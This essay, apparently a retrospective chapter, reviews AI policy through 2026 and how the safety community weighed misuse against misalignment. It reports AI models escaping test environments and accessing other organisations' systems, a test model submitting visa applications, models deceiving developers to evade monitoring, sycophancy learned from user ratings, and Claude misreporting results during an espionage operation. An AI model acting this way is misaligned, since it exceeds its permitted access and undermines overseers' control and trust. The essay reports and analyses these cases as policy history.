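Another reader looked at places where the community had less influence. China regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, and in 2023 it required developers of generative AI to evaluate their training data and test their models' outputs. The European Union drafted its AI Act before concern about extinction was widespread. This suggests that governments regulate AI without help from people who worry about extinction. But the reader also thought that key parts of Biden's order clearly reflected such worries. Without them, the order would probably have looked more like the White House's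 earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covered issues such as discrimination and privacy.

This reply seems the best supported of the three. Governments had several reasons to regulate AI, and the community most influenced what the rules covered. The American government that took office in January 2025 is a stronger test, because it cared about AI but had little sympathy for the community.

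### Revocation and the states

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. This ended the requirement to report large training runs. The American testing institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

States then passed some of the laws that Congress had not. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

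Federal politicians tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The dispute continued in September 2026, as the Senate worked on a federal framework. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged senators not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. It asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. By then, demand for safety rules extended well beyond the AI safety community. The letter was signed by the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, but also by Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute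 for Family Studies.

The European Union kept its AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control over AI among the risks developers should assess.

### Testing models for the ability to hack

The Trump administration returned to model testing in June 2026 because of cybersecurity. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes an order asking AI companies to let the government assess frontier models before release. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar order because he had concerns about it, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The final version set 30 days of early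 access, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026).

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out this process:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for how well a model can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
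3. A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies and give it access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences first.

Every step for developers is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that was very good at deceiving its developers but poor at hacking would not be covered.

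The White House finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what the tests measured or what happened to a model that did badly.

Meanwhile, the public had begun to learn of AI systems misbehaving. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed tests in which models had reached outside the test environment.

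On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed on four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor who checks them as well
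- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that problems get fixed

The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

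A task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force planned a reporting system for security breaches and other problems, and its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". It also ordered a report on AI risks covering three subjects, including "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

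These events are a fair test of Hobbhahn's story, because an AI getting out of its test environment resembles the model in his story that tries to escape a data centre. The real incidents were much milder than most of those he imagined, yet they led to a presidential accord and a task force within months. Schubert was right that people would not treat them like oil spills. It is less clear that he was right about governments' strength against economic incentives, since the companies' promises were voluntary.

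The incidents of 2026 were roughly the kind of gradual warning that would have made Yudkowsky more optimistic in 2013, but the government gained no new power to stop a dangerous model.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government is also a large customer. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who decides how the military may use AI.

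Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax them. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk under a 2018 law. This label stopped the military and its contractors from using Claude. Federal agencies were also to cut ties with Anthropic, and military contractors were not to do even unrelated business with it.

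Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled for the company, as ABC News reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude but could not mount a campaign to punish the company over a contract disagreement, as Popular AI explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

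On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic under the 2018 law. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the majority found "ample support" for treating this as a national security risk. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

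Hardly anyone in the safety community had planned for a government that would treat a developer's safety restrictions as the danger. The Pentagon's position is defensible, since elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. But a developer that expects to lose government business over its restrictions has a reason to set fewer.

### Weaknesses in encryption

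Two months later, the government and Anthropic were cooperating closely on another matter. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December 2026, said that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had told the government first, and they withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

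VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did.

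This is the closest any government has come to the pause the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023, although it covered one line of research rather than the training of more powerful models. Some experts thought even that was too much. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that researchers should disclose such results carefully but shouldn't slow down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies.

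VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays their release. He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If that is accurate, the voluntary process in the June order has become close to compulsory in practice. But this is one journalist's account, and he does not name the models or explain why the administration objected to them.

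Secrecy is partly justified here, because publishing details of a weakness in encryption would help attackers. But it means researchers can't learn from the government's findings, and voters can't judge whether the government rejects models for good reasons.

### Noticing, acting and acting for safety

The old expectation contained at least three predictions: governments would not notice the danger in time, they would not act on it, and if they did act, it would not be for safety reasons.

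The first expectation, that governments would not act, has failed most clearly. Heads of government discussed catastrophic risk from AI in 2023, when the systems could do little harm, and the White House now has a task force named after superintelligence. Governments may still misunderstand the danger or overlook the system that causes it. Public attention is uneven. The forum post *Alone again* describes students starting a new semester and football fans starting a new season as if nothing unusual were happening, although anyone could read the evidence about AI in an afternoon. This resembles Latané and Darley's smoky room, so Yudkowsky's description of ordinary people has proved more accurate than the forecast others drew from it.

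The second has mostly failed. Since 2022 the United States has restricted chip exports, required reports on training runs and then dropped the requirement, tested models, excluded a leading developer from military work and asked companies to pause research. But it has not passed a federal law that limits the training or release of dangerous models. In September 2026, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's increasingly urgent warnings were meeting "political intransigence" in Washington.

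On the third, the pessimists' predictions have held up best, at least for the American federal government. Its strongest actions in 2026 protected military control and encryption. Misalignment appears mainly in the voluntary accord and in a report that the task force has yet to receive. Protecting encryption makes people safer, and a review designed to catch hacking ability might also catch some misaligned models. But officials have not used their strongest powers to stop a company from building a system it can't control. California, New York and the European Union have done more of this work, though they have less power over the developers.

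The Trump administration's record is also evidence about why governments act. The administration first removed rules that reflected the safety community's concerns, then returned to oversight when models became good at hacking. This suggests that governments will respond to a security threat without much prompting, while rules about misalignment depend more on people asking for them. But the safety community may have helped prompt the return to oversight too, since many of its members work at the companies that warned the NSA.

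Barnett was therefore right about attention but too optimistic about what would follow. He expected rules to get stricter as AI improved. In 2025, AI improved quickly, but federal rules on developers got looser, and most of what replaced them was voluntary. He gave no date for his general forecast, so a strong federal law could still prove him right. But advocates who followed his advice in 2023 and assumed regulation would come would have stopped pushing for it before the federal rules were loosened.

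His most precise forecast is still unresolved. He gave a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. His examples included testing a model in a simulation, questioning it after altering its weights, and using a second model as a lie detector. California's law comes closest. It requires developers to report certain kinds of deception when they discover them, but doesn't require them to look for deception with tests like these.

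Three years without such a rule is weak evidence against his forecast of a 60% to 90% chance over about eleven years. If the chance is the same every year, that forecast implies only a 23% to 47% chance of a rule by December 2026. With eight years left, the same assumption lowers his range to between 48% and 81%.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since asked for stronger measures: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. The pause is aimed at recursive self-improvement. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

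*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning it would serve the companies being regulated. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

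Governments had not come close to a serious response by August 2025, according to Yudkowsky and Soares in "Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?", part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They had met policymakers who thought the companies had AI under control, and people in the industry who thought regulation would fix the problem. Google's chief executive, for example, had called the underlying risk "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as it rose.

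David Krueger, who helped set up Britain's testing institute, has a similar complaint about the work governments already do. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he has called many of the methods there "silly" and "BS". He now campaigns for governments to end the race to superintelligence.

Whether the 2026 response counts as serious depends on the danger. For hacking and encryption, the government has skilled staff, access to unreleased models and apparently some willingness to stop a release, much more than it had in August 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, but no government has proposed one. In December 2026 the companies were asking the government to restrain them, while the president still held that they should police themselves.

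## 2023 to 2026: more weight on misuse

The American government's strongest actions on AI in 2026 concerned possible misuse, such as hacking and breaking encryption. The AI safety community had long treated misuse as a lesser problem. Its main worry was that nobody would be able to control advanced AI.

### Why misalignment came first

OpenAI began in December 2015 partly as a defence against misuse. Elon Musk, one of its founders, argued that if everybody had powerful AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. Scott Alexander replied within days, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), that the main danger was a Dr. Amoral, who would build a superintelligence without taking precautions. Publishing everything, he argued, would help Dr. Amoral catch up with more careful developers. Alexander was less afraid of a villain called Dr. Evil. If Dr. Evil had a superintelligent AI and could actually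 use it, the right response was to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would have found a way to control it.

Some invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that anyone can control the first superintelligence, and a 20% chance that whoever controls it has terrible aims. The chance of losing control is then 90%, and the chance of misuse by a controller is 2% (0.1 × 0.2). If the 20% stays fixed, misuse is the more likely disaster only when the chance of control is above about 83%.

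However, the argument assumes that the first dangerous AI will be a superintelligence. If AI improves gradually, for years it will be too weak to take over the world but able to help with a crime. A hacker needs only a model that follows instructions most of the time. The low weight on misuse therefore came partly from assuming the same fast takeoff that made compute look unimportant.

The community's main funder saw misuse as a risk. An early review, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, mentions AI as a weapon or a tool of social control alongside misaligned agents. But Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, chose a paper on five technical problems that could cause accidents as his example of the kind of research he would be most excited to fund. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes technical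 research as a way to prevent accidents, and policy work as a way to prepare society for major advances.

### Early work on misuse

In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* to draw more attention to malicious use, which they wrote had received less than unintended harm. Several of them, including Dafoe, Steinhardt and Amodei, were well known in the AI safety community. Their report followed a workshop in Oxford a year earlier and covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years.

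"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" divided the threats into digital, physical and political. In the digital case, a fraudster has to choose between sending one crude email to a million people and studying a single victim carefully. AI could study every victim, so the fraudster could send a million tailored emails. Physical threats included drone attacks, and political ones included surveillance, fake videos and targeted propaganda.

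Some of their proposals later became normal practice. They suggested assessing the risks of research before publishing it and offering "central access", in which a developer keeps a system on its own computers and lets others use it remotely. They also wanted research into monitoring AI-relevant resources, which could include chips.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (11 February 2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that it had become usual to divide AI risks into misuse, where a person acts unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. They added a third category, structure, for harm that comes from the situation people are in. For example, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected her in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would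 make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 three days after that article. It said people might use the model to write fake news, spam or abuse, and at first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of articles by GPT-2. The full model's articles scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 for those by a version half its size. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

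Many researchers had called the delay a publicity stunt. It probably prevented little harm, and in August two recent graduates built a similar model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. But the delay set a precedent for thinking about misuse before a release. In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and sold access over the internet, much as Brundage and colleagues had suggested.

The AI safety community knew about misuse years before 2023, and in a 2021 survey it was one of the main scenarios AI risk researchers considered. It got less of the technical work because preventing it seemed like a job for policy specialists, the police and the security industry.

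### Rules about release

That changed when companies began to write down which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The details differ, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it.
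2. It tests new models to see how close they are to the threshold.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company must add protections or hold the model back. The protections include filters that block dangerous answers and better security against theft.

Each framework also has thresholds for AI that acts or does AI research on its own, so companies did not drop the older concern. But concern about biology was the first to change how they released their leading models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that uplift trials in biology contributed to that decision. OpenAI applied stricter protections to ChatGPT's agent two months later. Both companies called this a precaution because neither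 had proof that its model had reached the threshold.

Biology and hacking became so important partly because misuse is easier to test for than misalignment. A company can run an uplift study, but there is no equally simple test for a model's aims, especially if the model might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Governments also had long experience with biological weapons. Biden's 2023 order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold.

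By November 2026 the testing had become elaborate. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, notes that biological abilities take up pages 7 to 22 of the system card OpenAI published with GPT-6.2. One evaluation used unpublished results from 21 experiments to check whether the model could predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. Another measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms the model could carry out on its own.

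### Uplift studies in biology

The first sizeable studies of whether AI helps attackers found little uplift. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an experiment in which RAND, an American research institute, had teams of researchers play terrorists planning a biological attack. Eight teams had the internet and one of two AI models, while four had only the internet, according to a forum summary, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*. Experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with one model averaged 0.12 points more than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other averaged 0.56 less. Neither difference was statistically significant.

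OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the experts had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with access to the model and 0.25 points higher for students with access, but again neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, and noted that information alone is not enough to make a biological weapon.

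These results were weak evidence of safety. With so few teams, the RAND study could have missed a large effect, and OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large ones. Walsh (2024) argued that neither study was conclusive. Both also tested what people could write down rather than their lab work, which is often the harder part of biology.

Meanwhile, models got much better at answering questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. It was unclear whether a novice could turn those answers into successful laboratory work.

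*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial on this, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks resembling steps in making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models had no safety filters. Participants had no teachers and had to work out which materials to use.

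Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the true effect could be large in either direction, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, but both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

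The result surprised experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict it. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%. The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disastrous disease outbreak in 2028, on purpose or by accident. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result, but rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

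One explanation was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that comes from experience and is hard to learn from text. If so, better chatbots wouldn't help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this by reviewing the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original coding suggested that 56 people had made the right choices on paper but only 12 of them (21%) had succeeded at the bench. But many of the 56 had used the wrong materials or approach, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

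The 2025 models were therefore a large part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) similarly warns against relying on a lack of laboratory experience to keep people safe.

The uplift was already large on work that needs only a computer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 57 novices answered hard biology questions and did programming tasks with or without AI. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests where the two could be compared. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. The study's design was weaker than the laboratory trial's, since ten participants alternated between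 working with and without AI in a fixed order.

Some later studies have changed the comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices planned with an unreleased model called Beam and ten with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, including nine of the ten who used Beam. The trial was too small to show much, but the comparison matters because a model can pass this kind of test if it's no more helpful than a rival model. If every developer uses this comparison, small increases could add up to a large uplift without any one release appearing responsible.

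Uplift to novices may also become the wrong thing to measure. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents could begin to operate specialised biology software, which might reduce the expertise people need. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some companies are limiting how quickly the public gets access to such agents.

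All of this is evidence about capability. There is no public record of a biological attack that depended on AI.

### Hacking, fraud and propaganda

Attackers have already used AI for hacking. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November, it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a small number of them.

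Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its claims. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for anyone else to confirm its account. The company also sells AI for cyber defence, which gives it some commercial stake in the story. But the abilities it described are consistent with the government's alarm about hacking in 2026.

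The kind of fraud that Brundage and colleagues forecast had appeared even earlier. In 2019, thieves imitated an executive's voice, apparently with AI, and persuaded the head of a British energy company to send them about $243,000. In 2024, the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video call in which the other participants were fake.

People also use AI for propaganda, but its effects are harder to find. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, October 2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know its purpose, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The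 Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention.

Much of this was ordinary propaganda work that AI made cheaper. Getting an article into a newspaper shows that an operation reached an audience, but not that it changed anyone's mind. OpenAI's report also covers only people who used OpenAI's products and got caught, so it may miss the most skilful operators.

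### AI-enabled coups

Most misuse tests are designed around a criminal or a terrorist. In April 2025 Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on misuse by people who already have power. They argued that anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do those people's jobs, a small group might no longer need them.

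They described three ways this could happen:

- A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader alone.
- Somebody at an AI company builds secret loyalties into models, which the government and the armed forces then adopt.
- A few people get sole access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

The basic worry goes back to at least 2018. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe pointed out that many authoritarian governments had fallen because the army wouldn't fire on citizens, a protection that autonomous weapons might remove. He thought such dangers, including automated surveillance, could come from the AI of 2018 with more data, sensors and computing power. States were already using face recognition to track people.

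Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed rules against AI systems helping with coups, independent checks for secret loyalties, and wider sharing of powerful systems among the bodies that are supposed to restrain one another. The last proposal conflicts with the usual approach to misuse of limiting dangerous abilities to a few trusted people. That approach works against terrorists, but it also creates the third route to a coup. The American testing process of June 2026, which gives chosen partners a model first, may be sensible for fixing security flaws, but outsiders must then rely on the good intentions of the government and the developer.

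Alignment doesn't solve the problem either, because the leader of a coup would want a perfectly obedient army of AI systems. Nobody has used AI to replace a country's soldiers and officials, but the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was already about which orders an AI system should refuse.

### Harm to chatbot users

Chatbots can also hurt the people who use them. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific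 protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

Courts have yet to decide most of these claims, and it's hard to tell how often a chatbot changes the outcome. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that each week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been at risk anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them.

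Most of these cases aren't misuse as defined here, because nobody was trying to cause harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would probably call them accidents with structural causes, since companies compete for people's time and people enjoy talking to a chatbot that flatters them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and said one cause was training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is a mild form of misalignment, in which a system learns to win approval instead of being helpful, and alignment researchers had warned about it for years.

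The harm is serious for the people affected, but the AI safety community could still have been right to give it little weight. Suppose chatbots contribute to 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose a large biological uplift adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disastrous outbreak, as the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues estimated. If the outbreak would kill 10 million people, the added risk would cause an average of 40,000 deaths a year, and the biological work matters far more. If it would kill 100,000, the smallest death toll that counted in the survey, the average would be only 400 deaths a year, and the chatbots do more harm.

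The argument from scale depends on very large disasters being possible, which most of the community believes. The argument is weaker for the companies, because a business that sells a product to children has a duty to make it safe even if a pandemic would be worse.

### The complaint that misuse got too much attention

Some people in the AI safety community think it overcorrected towards misuse. They say advocates emphasised bioweapons because terrorists sounded normal to politicians, unlike a superintelligence that escapes control, even when the advocates thought loss of control was more likely.

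This could matter because the two dangers need different policies. If the main danger is terrorists using a chatbot, a company can train almost any model, as long as it filters the answers and keeps the model's weights secure. Those protections do little if the danger is the model, because it could cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it. A government that worries only about foreign enemies may even decide that its own companies should build more powerful models faster.

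Some of what happened fits this complaint. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and stressed crime and national security. The American order of June 2026 covers models based only on their hacking ability. People may also be less inclined to believe a warning about superintelligence if they heard for years that chatbots would help terrorists and then read that novices with AI were no more likely to complete the main tasks in the 2025 trial.

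But it's hard to show that work on misuse took resources from work on misalignment, since both grew. Much of the work on misuse also helps with misalignment. A government that can test models before release, learn of incidents and prevent the theft of model weights is better prepared for either danger. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, made a similar point to Canadian members of parliament, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He asked whether models that might help someone make an extremely powerful bioweapon should be open-source, and said that some of the same foundations would help with loss of control, which was his own worry.

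The complaint is most convincing about advocates who said things they didn't believe, and less so about testing, where concern about misuse gave companies and governments a reason to build skills that few of them would have built for misalignment alone.

### Which kinds of misuse were underweighted

The four tests give different results for different kinds of harm.

| Harm | Was low weight documented? | Did it occur? | Did the evidence justify more weight? | Would more work have helped? |
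|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes, from about 2021 | Probably |
| Fraud and propaganda | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | A little |
| Biological attacks | Before 2023 | No | Not clearly | Unknown |
| AI-enabled coups | Before 2025 | No | Probably | Unknown |
| Harm to chatbot users | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Probably |

Hacking is the only scenario that comes close to passing all four tests. Brundage and colleagues described automated hacking in 2018, and by 2021 language models could write working code, four years before the espionage that Anthropic reported. The hardest test is whether more work would have helped, because the computer security industry is far larger than the AI safety community. But AI companies can see how customers use their models, and outside security firms can't. The attackers in the Chinese operation had already broken into several organisations before Anthropic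 shut them out, so better monitoring might have stopped them sooner.

Fraud and propaganda also happened roughly as forecast. But banks, social media companies, universities and governments were all working on them, especially after Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, so a few dozen AI safety researchers would have added little.

The community increased its work on biological attacks before there was clear evidence of danger, as the evidence dilemma requires. Earlier models could barely have helped anyone carry out an attack, and it's hard to fault the community for doing too little when no such attack has happened. It may have done too much, judging by the forecasts for the 2025 trial, but newer models give better advice, and a trial with them might have a different result.

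The risk of AI-enabled coups can't pass the second test unless a coup occurs, which is a good reason not to wait until it does. The possible harm is very large and might be permanent. Few people worked on the risk before 2025, although Dafoe had described most of the mechanism by 2018 and the argument didn't depend on any recent discovery. The case for giving it more weight therefore rests on probability and leverage, both still very hard to estimate.

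## What surveys, budgets and scored forecasts show

Much of the evidence so far about the community's priorities comes from what a few prominent people wrote. Budgets, staff counts and surveys cover many more people, but they were not designed to measure how much weight each scenario received.

### Spending from 2014 to 2016

In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of something similarly permanent. In 2014 nearly all of this work took place at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had programmes. Farquhar's figures for each organisation give roughly these shares:

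| Year | Total | Technical research | Strategy and policy | Ethics, outreach and training | MIRI's share of technical research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | 72% | 28% | 0% | 70% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | 71% | 23% | 6% | 40% |

MIRI's agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the training of large neural networks that later produced language models. In 2014, therefore, almost no money was spent on technical safety research into the kind of AI that companies went on to build. This had changed a good deal by November 2016, when Christiano published his proposal, mainly because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain had begun to employ safety researchers. But at the $300,000 a year that Farquhar assumed each researcher cost, the companies' $1.6 million paid for only about five people, fewer than MIRI's seven research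 fellows.

Spending on strategy and policy nearly doubled in two years, but its share of total spending halved. Only one of the 45 entries in Farquhar's data is labelled international relations, a small team at Yale that he guessed spent $20,000 in 2016. He warned that guidance for policymakers could later have gaps.

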